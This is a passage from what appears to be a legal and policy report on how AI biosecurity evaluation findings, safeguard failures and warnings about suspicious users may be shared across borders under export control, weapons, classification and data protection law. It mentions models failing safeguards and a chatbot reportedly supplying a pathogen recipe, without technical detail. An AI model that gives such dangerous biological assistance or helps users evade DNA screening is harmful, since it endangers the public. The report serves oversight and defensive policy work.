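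Exporters also need a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to Chinese military intelligence, and Americans need permission to support its work even if the information involved is uncontrolled. The State Department's policy is to refuse exports of military technical data to China.

Within these limits, an American developer can probably still warn a Chinese one that a type of safeguard has failed, provided the warning contains no technical instructions and the sender has no reason to expect it to be used for weapons or military intelligence. The Chinese developer's reply must comply with Chinese law. Such warnings could go through the AI channel that the two governments announced in September 2026, but sharing controlled technology through it would still require a licence.

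### One visitor under four laws

Suppose an evaluator shows a transcript containing listed biological technology to a foreign specialist visiting for a week. Nobody emails anything or takes the transcript out of the room.

| Where they meet | Is this an export? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, to the visitor's country | Her citizenship or permanent residence |
| European Union | No, but it may be technical assistance | Where she lives, and any known or officially notified weapons or military use |
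| United Kingdom | No, but the weapons-purpose controls may apply | What the evaluator knows about use abroad |
| China | Probably, if a Chinese person or organisation provides it | Whether the recipient is foreign |

A visitor who takes a copy home from any of the four places is exporting it. US law may also still bind an American visiting Berlin, because the EAR's restrictions on US persons apply abroad.

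### Two duties in the Biological Weapons Convention

All these export controls help governments carry out the BWC, which contains two duties that can conflict. Article III bars states from transferring biological weapons to anyone, or helping a state "in any way" to acquire them. Article X commits them to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents, as Brockmann and Héau set out.

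Articles III and X conflict less than they appear to, since Article III concerns weapons and Article X concerns peaceful purposes. But the same virology advice can serve either purpose, and the sender often cannot verify which one the recipient intends. Under a licensing system, an official makes that judgement. Countries outside the Australia Group have long complained that its members judge too harshly and so deny them the exchange promised in Article X. In 2021 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that made a similar complaint about export controls in general.

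Members of the Group reply that reliable controls make trade possible, because suppliers are more willing to sell when they trust the checks. The low number of EU denials partly supports this, but it excludes sales and exchanges that nobody attempted because getting a licence looked too difficult.

Article X binds states and mainly concerns information for the peaceful use of biological agents, so it gives a foreign laboratory no right to demand a transcript. A fix to a chatbot's safeguards is only loosely related to peaceful use. Article X also calls for cooperation in preventing disease, which is a better basis for sharing warnings and improvements to screening. A government that refuses to share a transcript under Article III could often still send a warning or a fix, which would answer part of the complaint.

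### Is a good-faith evaluator at risk of prosecution?

Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers could breach the BWC unintentionally. The treaty binds states, so an individual's legal risk comes from the national criminal laws that implement it. Most of these laws concern physical agents and why someone has them. A transcript is not a biological agent, so an evaluator who only questions a model is unlikely to commit the main offences.

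Section 175 of the US federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The definition of "for use as a weapon" excludes protective purposes, "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 similarly bans agents of a type and in a quantity that have no peaceful justification. Testing an AI model to improve its safeguards is a protective purpose on any ordinary reading of these laws.

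Other offences concern information itself. Section 842(p) of the US code makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction, either intending that someone will use it for a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient intends to do so. An evaluator who sends a transcript to a vetted institute has neither that intention nor that knowledge. He would be at real risk of prosecution if he sent it to someone who had told him about a planned attack.

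British evaluators also have to consider section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to collect or keep information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose, so a transcript with correct advice on a dangerous pathogen could easily meet that description. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the Act has expressly listed academic research and journalism as possible excuses, though others can also qualify. Once the accused produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

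A company's safety tester should have a strong defence, particularly if she works with AISI. But the defence depends on why she has the transcript, and an employee who keeps a copy on her own laptop after the project ends will find that harder to explain. Her employer should record who may hold each transcript, for what purpose and until when.

Germany's War Weapons Control Act bans making biological weapons and promoting their development or production, and even reckless promotion can be an offence. An evaluator who ignored clear signs that a recipient wanted a weapon could therefore break the law without sharing the recipient's aim. China's Biosecurity Law bans helping others to obtain biological weapons, but an evaluator there probably faces more legal risk from the laws on exports and state secrets, which can apply to an honest exchange.

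Based on the available law, a careful evaluator seems unlikely to be prosecuted for a weapons offence. An honest mistake about an export licence is the more realistic risk. Legal advice matters most when a test moves from text to a laboratory. A tester who grows a dangerous organism to check whether a model's instructions work possesses the kind of agent that weapons laws were written to control, and may need permits whatever her purpose. INHR recommends that red-teamers avoid laboratory checks that could create something dangerous and use safe substitutes instead.

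## Government secrecy and how classified findings reach foreign partners

Export controls apply to information because of what it contains, while security classification applies only after an official decides to restrict particular information to cleared people who need it. The two systems are separate, so an export licence does not let anyone send a classified finding abroad, and an unclassified finding may still need a licence.

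### Who can classify a finding

The main American rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. They remain in force, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises the classification system from within the National Archives.) An official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

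- The official has written authority to classify.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The subject falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

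The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause to national security. Information is "Confidential" if disclosure would cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials who have significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. They may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, or classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

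A biological evaluation would nearly always meet the order's subject and damage requirements for classification, but it would often fail the ownership requirement. A developer that tests its own model with its own staff and money owns the results, so no official can classify them under the order, however dangerous they are. The developer can send them to a foreign institute if export law allows it.

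Telling the government about a result does not give it ownership of that result. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of test tubes into a White House office building to brief officials on AI and pandemics. According to RAND, he said a chatbot had given him the recipe for their contents. Officials could have classified their own notes on what this meant for American defences, but what Casagrande already knew did not become the government's unless it had commissioned his work.

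A developer that also works for the government, as a contractor or grantee, must protect any information it produces that it thinks needs classifying and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order defines "information" as material that the government owns, commissioned or controls, so a safety test unrelated to the contract should be exempt. A cautious company may still wait for the agency's decision, which could take longer than the test.

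In a joint test, ownership of the results depends on each side's role. If CAISI's staff write and run the questions, the government has produced the results. If the developer runs them at CAISI's request, it has arguably produced the results "for" the government. The order does not define "control", so it is unclear whether an agency that receives a developer's transcript controls the information or only its own copy. The narrower interpretation makes more sense, because otherwise a company could lose the right to discuss its own model by reporting a problem with it. The two sides can avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance which results belong to the company. The developer can also run its own tests first, so that it has a record from before the government was involved.

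The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the voluntary review of new models. It also told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Paul Weiss points out that the public may never see the benchmarks. The order does not mention biology, but if agencies tested for biological capabilities in the same way, a developer might learn that its model had crossed a threshold and not be free to tell a foreign institute how.

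Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. For example, if CAISI compared reports from five developers, its comparison might be classified Secret even though each developer could lawfully send its own report abroad.

A test built on classified threat intelligence is classified from the start, at least in part. For example, an agency might know which technical problem is holding back a hostile group and ask whether a model can solve it. That question would reveal the intelligence, so the question and any later document that restates or paraphrases it carry the same classification. The agency would have to run the test on computers approved for secrets, and might tell the developer's uncleared safety team only that the model had failed. The developer can still ask for an unclassified score.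 Officials must mark which parts of a document are classified and, whenever practicable, put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum or prepare a version that more people can read.

It is unclear how much classified biological testing the US government now plans. Pistillo and Stix describe a 2024 presidential memorandum under which other agencies would run voluntary classified tests alongside the American AI institute's unclassified ones. President Trump replaced that memorandum on June 5, 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text orders standard methods for testing AI at "appropriate classification levels" but does not mention biological misuse. It also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which may cover more.

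Staff with security clearances who think an agency has classified too much can challenge the decision and eventually appeal to a government panel. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. An appeal therefore can't be relied on to get a finding declassified before a model is released.

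### Can a private finding be secret from birth?

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the ownership rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, as Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and the information's legal name is Restricted Data.

Under the Energy Department's more cautious rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing, according to eCFR. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not give details, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1045.90*. A private researcher may therefore hold information that the doctrine already treats as secret but that no official has examined.

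In 1979, the government used the Act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, said he had used only unclassified sources. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but feared that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

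The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that gave the secret away. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another newspaper printed a second letter containing the secret, the government dropped its case. An appeals court then cancelled the injunction, and the article appeared in November.

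MTSU describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but it is a weak one because a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts and the appeals court never decided whether he was right. The facts of the case are more useful than the ruling, because Morland had combined public information into something the government considered secret, and a language model can do that in seconds. Developers should keep their nuclear and biological transcripts separate so that a suspected nuclear secret does not delay the biological results.

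Free speech law makes it hard to extend this kind of secrecy to other subjects. American courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, orders that forbid speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, the government's own secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint", though they also see the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for it. A court might accept a narrow order against publishing a working procedure for a weapon, but the government would have much more trouble justifying an order that stopped a developer from telling AISI that a filter had failed.

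Patent law gives officials another way to restrict private information. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the patent office to order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. The Act might affect someone who tries to patent a new way of screening DNA orders, but it does not apply to a test report that nobody wants to patent.

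The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear information known as *Restricted Data*, which the Department of Energy defines as covering the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. No comparable law makes a dangerous biological procedure secret when a private company's model writes it. Officials who want to keep the procedure private have to rely on export controls, weapons law, contract terms or persuasion.

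In 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out key details of research on a dangerous virus, but it could not compel them to. It later withdrew its objections to revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in 2012. One of the research teams was Dutch, and the Dutch government made its lead researcher apply for an export licence before publishing, so the binding restriction came from export law rather than secrecy rules.

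Congress could try to pass a "born secret" law for biology, which would make discoveries secret automatically. This would close a gap, because a company can currently publish a privately produced transcript without breaking any classification rule. But governments built most of the early nuclear weapons laboratories, while hospitals, universities and companies around the world study pathogens to treat people. Under such a law, a vaccine researcher might need clearance to read her own results, and her foreign colleagues might not be able to read them at all. The Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose seem a better model, since they would restrict a small amount of new data without making it a state secret.

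### Sending a classified finding abroad

Suppose an American agency uses classified intelligence to test a developer's model and finds that the model solves the hostile group's technical problem. The agency wants to warn AISI, and AISI wants to warn its counterpart in Canada.

The agency first needs a **security agreement** between the two governments. The United States has such agreements with dozens of countries, including one with Britain that dates from 1961. The recipient typically promises to protect the information about as well as the sender does, to use it only for the agreed purpose and not to pass it on without permission. The agreement does not require sharing, so American officials must still decide whether this finding should go to Britain. The looser agreements between AI security institutes, covered in a later section, cannot replace a security agreement.

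These agreements are between governments, so the finding has to travel through government channels. They don't allow a developer to email it from its San Francisco office to its London office. The company also needs official approval to hold classified information, and the officials who grant it check whether foreign owners or investors could influence the company.

The next requirement is **clearance and need to know**. Under the White House's 2009 order, a person must be found eligible for access, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. The security agreement lets the American agency rely on British vetting for AISI's staff. Access is harder for a developer's staff. Hersman expects that cleared people in industry will remain few, that clearance will stay slow and that only US citizens will get it. The government can give foreigners limited access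 in rare cases, but a developer cannot rely on those exceptions when staffing a safety team.

Even an American engineer with clearance might not qualify for access, because "need to know" means needing the information to perform or assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function". Improving a company's commercial filter may not count as one. The agency can solve this by making the improvement part of an official biodefence project, but it should do so before anyone needs the finding urgently.

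AISI then needs **originator consent** before it can tell the Canadians, even though Canada is a close American ally and probably has its own agreement with Washington. If the finding draws on both American and British intelligence, both governments have to agree. Inside the United States, one agency can usually pass a secret to another without asking, unless the originating agency has marked the document to require permission.

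Originator control causes a problem for filters. If a cleared engineer writes classified information into a filter rule, the rule becomes classified too. The company could not run it on ordinary commercial servers, and the engineer's foreign colleagues could not maintain it.

Information from abroad also has an originator. A report that AISI gives CAISI in confidence becomes "foreign government information", and American officials must presume that leaking it would damage national security. They may use lighter precautions for less sensitive material, such as letting people without clearance read it if they need to. AISI should therefore write on the report whether CAISI may show it to the model's developer. Otherwise, the developer might never receive the warning and so might not know to repair the model.

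Most recipients will see only an **unclassified summary**, the tearline described earlier. It might be one sentence: "A widely used type of safeguard failed in our tests, so check yours before your next release." It leaves out the hostile group, its technical problem, and anything that would reveal how the agency found out. The originating agency has to approve the wording, and someone must also check the summary against export controls.

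A foreign employee can read this summary, but her cleared colleague cannot tell her the reasons behind it. She may have to either rebuild a safeguard without knowing why or ignore a warning that might be important. AISI could help by having a cleared official read the full finding and confirm that the summary is accurate.

Controlled information is a middle option between a secret and a public summary. Pistillo and Stix suggest that an institute could mark information about early signs of a dangerous capability as "controlled" and classify it only if necessary. American agencies already have a category called controlled unclassified information. People can receive it without a security clearance, but an agency may still exclude foreigners. For a transcript that contains no intelligence, controlled status is usually more practical than classification.

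In an emergency, an agency head can authorise the disclosure of classified information to people who are not normally eligible to receive it, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. This could let officials consult a foreign virologist during an attack, but it would not cover an ordinary safety test.

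### How Britain's rules differ

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Confidential, Secret and Top Secret | Official, Secret and Top Secret |
| Ordinary government documents | Unclassified | Official |
| Source of the rules | Executive order, with criminal penalties in separate laws | Government policy, with criminal penalties in separate laws |
| A company's own finding | Cannot be classified unless it concerns nuclear subjects | Outside the marking system, but criminal law can still protect it |
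| Clearance for foreign staff | Rare and limited | Possible for many posts, usually after several years' residence |

The level names can mislead American readers. Everything British officials write is at least "Official", so the marking does not make an AISI report classified in the American sense. AISI can add "Sensitive" to limit who reads a report without raising it to Secret.

British criminal law depends less on whether information is marked classified. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, prosecutors must usually prove that a civil servant or government contractor made a damaging disclosure, though members of the intelligence services face stricter rules. The National Security Act 2023 can also cover privately held information if someone restricts access to it to protect the country's safety or interests. The offence requires a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the person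 knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to those interests. A developer who sends a warning to an allied institute in good faith is very unlikely to have such a purpose.

British judges can ban publication more readily than American ones, but they face the same problem Warren did, that a ban achieves little once the material has been published elsewhere. In the 1980s the British government obtained injunctions against newspapers that reported on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights later held that keeping the ban in place after the book had come out in the United States violated freedom of expression.

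A developer in London can get a foreign virologist cleared more easily than a developer in California can. This helps when the secrets are British, but American officials may release a document on the condition that only British citizens read it. If AISI depends heavily on American intelligence, it will have to follow American limits on who can do the work.

### The proposal for an AI threat fusion centre

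In July 2026, Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where intelligence agencies and AI companies would exchange secrets. Companies would learn which threats are real and could design their tests and filters accordingly, while the government would learn how hostile users use the models. The centre would also run classified evaluations, judge whether particular information was too dangerous to release and send warnings during a crisis. She wants it to start with biological risks because companies and officials already have channels for sharing unclassified information about cyber threats but nothing similar for biology.

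A small group of cleared experts would do most of the centre's work, and other specialists could receive one-time briefings. Companies and agencies would share the costs and second staff to the centre. It would produce summaries at lower classification levels and downgrade documents on a timetable. Companies and officials would govern it jointly.

NSPM-11 offers a possible starting point. The White House gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. The agencies would work through the AI Security Center, a part of the National Security Agency that already collaborates with industry and allies (NSA 2025). But the partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft and other attacks, not to prevent its misuse in biology. Hersman calls the approach cyber-focused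 and ad hoc. The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced a centre like hers.

Foreign partners would get less from the American centre at first. Hersman thinks a fully joint international centre would take too long to negotiate, so she would connect the American one to existing networks, including the relationship between CAISI and AISI. It could later work with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Institutes outside that group would presumably have to rely on summaries. Under the NSPM-11 memorandum, the Secretary of State must also develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings with allies, but those findings concern threats from foreign AI, not weaknesses in American models.

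The most obvious civil liberties objection is that intelligence agencies could end up reading people's chatbot conversations. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and keep the centre out of domestic policing and foreign intelligence collection. But she would let companies send "suspicious actor patterns" and high-risk prompts, which can identify someone even without a name. If a pattern suggested an imminent attack, the centre would have to tell somebody who could find the person. A law specifying when it could do this would protect users better than a general promise to keep the centre separate from policing and intelligence collection.

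Privacy campaigners already distrust the policy she wants to build on. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), by contrast, reads the two June documents as a move towards more caution. EPIC's complaint is about how security agencies use AI, not about a fusion centre, but campaigners would also distrust a centre inside those agencies.

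After Anthropic's experience in June, a developer might also hesitate to share information for fear that a candid report would be used against it. Hersman admits that trust is low after what she calls a "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" process. She proposes barriers against using shared information for punishment, and liability protection for companies that take part in good faith. She compares her proposal to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. She also accepts that changing the export rules may require legislation.

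NSPM-11 could make that trust harder to build. It requires agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, including for threat intelligence and testing. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore stay in a fusion centre only under a temporary exception, which could make it less willing to tell officials about its worst results.

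The centre would also depend on what companies chose to bring. The America First Policy Institute points out that the most capable models are available only to their developers' own staff and so escape government testing. A voluntary centre would not close that gap. Outsiders could not easily check whether the centre was working, because most of its successes and mistakes would be secret. Its founding rules could at least require officials to write an unclassified summary of every serious finding about a safeguard, send it to foreign institutes by a deadline, and record their reasons whenever they withheld one.

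## Personal data about users, staff and patients

Most capability and mitigation information, such as a model's test scores or an update to filter software, contains no personal data, so data protection law does not restrict it. Anthropic's capability reports contain evaluation procedures, results and other evidence from testing, according to Pistillo and Stix. A sender can usually remove the personal data from such a report by deleting the names of the people who worked on it.

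Risk information is harder to clear for sharing because a warning about a suspicious user is often useless without the user's identity, which is personal data. Research data may also come from patients' samples, and export rules can require an employer to know its testers' nationalities.

The strictest general law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable living person. Britain has kept a very similar law. The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, so an American developer must follow it for its users in the EU.

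### Warning others about a suspicious user

Suppose a user in Germany spends weeks asking a model how to get a dangerous order past a DNA company's screening, and mentions a supplier in Britain. The developer closes the account and wants to warn the supplier and the British police.

**The legal basis** for a warning about a user is usually "legitimate interests", which requires the developer to weigh the reason for the disclosure against the user's interests. The GDPR's preamble supports using this basis to report a possible crime or public threat to a competent authority in an individual case. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that helping the police to detect crime is not, in principle, a private company's own legitimate interest. The two are compatible if the preamble covers occasional reports and the ruling mainly stops companies from routinely collecting data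 for the police. A developer also has its own interest in preventing misuse of its product.

The preamble supports disclosure only to authorities, so the developer has to rely on the balancing test alone when it shares data with the DNA supplier. The developer is more likely to pass that test if the danger is serious and the message is short. The supplier may need a name, an order number and a reason to check the order, but not weeks of the user's conversations.

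If someone's life is at risk, the developer can also rely on "vital interests". ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts shows that Anthropic added this basis in July 2026 to the part of its privacy policy on preventing abuse and protecting people's safety. The new policy also allows disclosure to authorities or others when Anthropic believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Users can see from that wording what may happen to their data, but each disclosure still needs a legal basis.

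**Data about suspected offences** gets extra protection. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a company may handle data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Countries differ on whether this rule covers suspicions. British law expressly includes allegations, but lets a company share them without consent when this is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts and serves a substantial public interest. In the Netherlands, a company may need a permit from the regulator to share a blacklist of suspected offenders with other companies. A developer should report what the user did and avoid calling him a criminal, but the restriction still applies if the message plainly implies a crime, however carefully it is worded.

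**Transfers out of the EU** need a further justification. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Britain has one, so the warning can go to the supplier and the police there. The American decision covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which government agencies and most non-profit evaluators cannot join.

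Without an adequacy decision, the sender can use standard contractual clauses, a set of promises approved by the Commission. The sender must also check that the recipient's national law will not override those promises. The clauses work for a developer or evaluator, but a foreign police force is unlikely to sign them.

The remaining exceptions are narrow. One covers important reasons of public interest recognised in EU or national law. Preventing a biological attack ought to qualify, but the developer should identify the law that recognises it. Another protects people's lives, but only when the person described in the data cannot give consent, so it is more likely to cover an unconscious patient than a user under suspicion. As a last resort, a company can make an occasional transfer for its own compelling interests, but it must inform both the regulator and the person concerned, which could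 alert an attacker. The developer's European subsidiary will often find it easier to tell the German police, who can contact their foreign counterparts.

### American limits on sharing conversations

A US developer must also consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts voluntary disclosure of what customers write. Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computers in mind. It is unclear how far it covers chatbots, so a cautious developer would assume that it applies.

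The Act's emergency exception lets a provider disclose communications to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. But the Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. On this wording, the developer could use the exception to send the conversation to the FBI but not to the British police.

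| Recipient | What the user wrote | Account details, such as name and email address |
|---|---|---|
| US agency, in an emergency | Allowed | Allowed |
| Foreign agency | Not allowed under the emergency exception | Probably allowed |
| Another company | Usually only with consent, or to protect the developer's own rights or property | Allowed |

These answers cover only the Act, and sharing a German user's account details still needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities order American companies directly to hand over some communications. Such an order avoids the problem, but the foreign agency has to know enough to ask for one.

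Paraphrasing does not solve the problem, because the Act's definition of "contents" includes information about a message's substance or meaning. The Act also does not clearly exempt a conversation once the developer has removed the user's name. If the recipient only needs to know how a filter failed, the developer's own testers should reproduce the failure and share their prompts instead of the user's.

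A person should read the flagged conversation before the developer warns anyone. Automated flags can be false alarms, as Anthropic found when it searched its contractor conversations. A mistaken warning could lead a supplier to stop selling to a legitimate virologist, who might never find out why.

EU law generally requires a company to tell people, if they ask, which recipients received their data. National law may allow the company to refuse when the answer would damage a criminal investigation, so a developer should check that law before sending a warning about someone. If the warning turns out to be wrong, the developer must usually correct its own record and tell the recipients.

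### When coded data stops being personal

Many recipients of personal data do not need to know whom it describes. If the organisers of a laboratory trial want an evaluator abroad to reread the participants' conversations with a model, they can replace each name with a code and withhold the list that links codes to names. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether the coded data was still personal for a recipient without the list.

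The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. According to the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the case began with the 2017 rescue of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, by the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB). The SRB asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments and passed coded versions of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025) reports that several of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about this in advance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, sided with them.

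The Court found that the comments, as personal opinions, related to the people who wrote them. But it also found that coded data is personal for a recipient only if that recipient could realistically identify the people. The Board still had to tell people that Deloitte was a recipient, because this duty depends on what the sender knows when it collects the data, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

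In the laboratory trial, the transcripts would remain personal data for the organisers, but might not be for the evaluator if nothing in them identified a participant. The organisers would still have to tell participants about outside evaluators at the start.

The same method works less well for real users, whose prompts often contain clues to their identity. A question about an unpublished experiment may identify the only laboratory running it. Anthropic separates flagged conversations from user IDs before training its safety filters on them, but its policy allows it to reconnect the two to enforce its rules. The conversations therefore remain personal data for Anthropic.

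Coding data does not stop it from being personal data when the purpose of sharing it is to identify someone. For example, developers could exchange scrambled versions of suspicious users' email addresses, and each could scramble its own customers' addresses the same way and look for matches. A company that found a match would know who the user was, so the scrambled address would be personal data for that company.

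In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. The consultation closed on October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) explains that data are anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant. A legal ban on trying to identify people can help to meet this test, but a ban in a contract carries less weight. An evaluator's promise not to look for names is therefore useful but unlikely to make a revealing transcript anonymous.

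EU legislation may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data. The Council, which represents the member states, rejected that approach in the position it adopted on October 21, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the current definition and add an Article 25a on when coded data is personal. Lewis Silkin considers this consistent with the Court's ruling, whereas The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that identifiers such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The effect will depend largely on how strictly regulators judge a recipient's ability to identify people. Parliament had not adopted its position when the Council acted, so senders should continue to follow the current law and the Court's ruling.

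### Genetic data from patients

A virus's genetic sequence describes the virus, but the sample it came from usually contains the patient's DNA too. The hospital's name and the sample date can also identify a patient in a small outbreak. Besides the legal basis that the GDPR requires for all personal data, human genetic data and health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law on public health or scientific research.

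In the United States, a separate Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202) has restricted access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data since April 2025. It applies to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", such as companies at least half owned by those countries and foreigners who live in them or work for their governments. A Chinese citizen living in California is not a covered person merely because of his citizenship, although the deemed export rule might apply to him.

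The rule applies when a collection exceeds any of these thresholds, counting all transactions with the same recipient over 12 months:

| Type of data | Number of Americans |
|---|---|
| Human genomes or parts of them | More than 100 |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins measured across the whole body | More than 1,000 |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face templates | More than 1,000 |
| Health data | More than 10,000 |
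| Combined identifiers, such as a name linked to an account | More than 100,000 |

Precise location data and financial data have separate thresholds. A warning about a few suspicious accounts is far below all of them, but a hospital's sequencing records could easily exceed the first.

Above the thresholds, Americans may not sell or license the data to these recipients. For human genomes and similar molecular data, the ban also covers access through employment, investment or a service contract. For other types of data, those arrangements are lawful if the American party follows federal security requirements. The rule applies even to coded, anonymised or encrypted data, so a dataset that counts as anonymous in France could still be restricted in the United States.

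However, the rule covers commercial arrangements, not every exchange between scientists. In one Justice Department example, an American and a researcher in a country of concern exchange human genetic data without payment while writing a paper. This is not a banned sale or licence, but it could become one if a university in that country funded the work in return for the data. Research under a US federal grant is exempt, as is sharing under certain international influenza agreements.

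The definition of human genetic data excludes pathogen data embedded in human datasets. A laboratory can therefore share a virus's sequence without counting it towards the first threshold, but it should remove the patient's DNA from the file before sharing it. Export controls still apply to any technology left in the file.

Recipients in other countries need a contract too. If an American company sells or licenses bulk data to a French institute, the contract must prohibit the institute from passing the data on in a similar deal with a country of concern or a covered person. The company must also report known or suspected breaches of that term to the Justice Department within 14 days.

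China restricts transfers in the other direction. Its regulations bar foreign organisations from collecting human genetic resources in China themselves or sending them abroad. They must work with a Chinese partner, and joint research generally needs government approval or, for some clinical trials, a filing. The rules cover samples containing human genes and genetic information derived from them, but generally exclude clinical records, medical images and protein data.

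Before giving the information to a foreign organisation, the Chinese partner must notify the health authorities and submit a backup copy. Some transfers, including those of genome sequences from more than 500 people, also need a security review. Removing human sequences may take a virus dataset outside these rules, but China's rules on pathogens and important data can still apply.

### Checking the nationality of staff and testers

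To apply the deemed export rule, an employer must know its staff's citizenships and permanent residences. But it can break employment law by misusing that information. US law bans most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Export controls rarely require it, because they treat all these people as US persons who need no licence. Advertising a biological tester job for "US citizens only" is therefore probably unlawful, even if the company is trying to comply with the ITAR.

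General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export checks with its checks on employees' right to work. The company had asked permanent residents for foreign passports that it had no right to demand. An employer can avoid this by handling export checks separately and asking only about people whose jobs involve controlled information. If someone needs a licence, the employer should base its decision on that requirement and not on assumptions about national origin, which can lead to a separate discrimination claim.

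British law treats nationality discrimination as a form of race discrimination. A London institute that excludes an Indian employee to comply with a US licence might therefore face a claim in Britain, where a US regulation does not have the force of statute. The clearance and screening routes for foreign staff in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) depend less on nationality, but they involve questions about a person's travel and contacts, which are more intrusive than a question about her passport.

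A European employer cannot use the GDPR's "legal obligation" basis to process staff data to comply with US rules, because the obligation must come from EU or member state law. The employer would normally rely on legitimate interests instead. Consent is a poor basis, since staff cannot easily refuse their employer.

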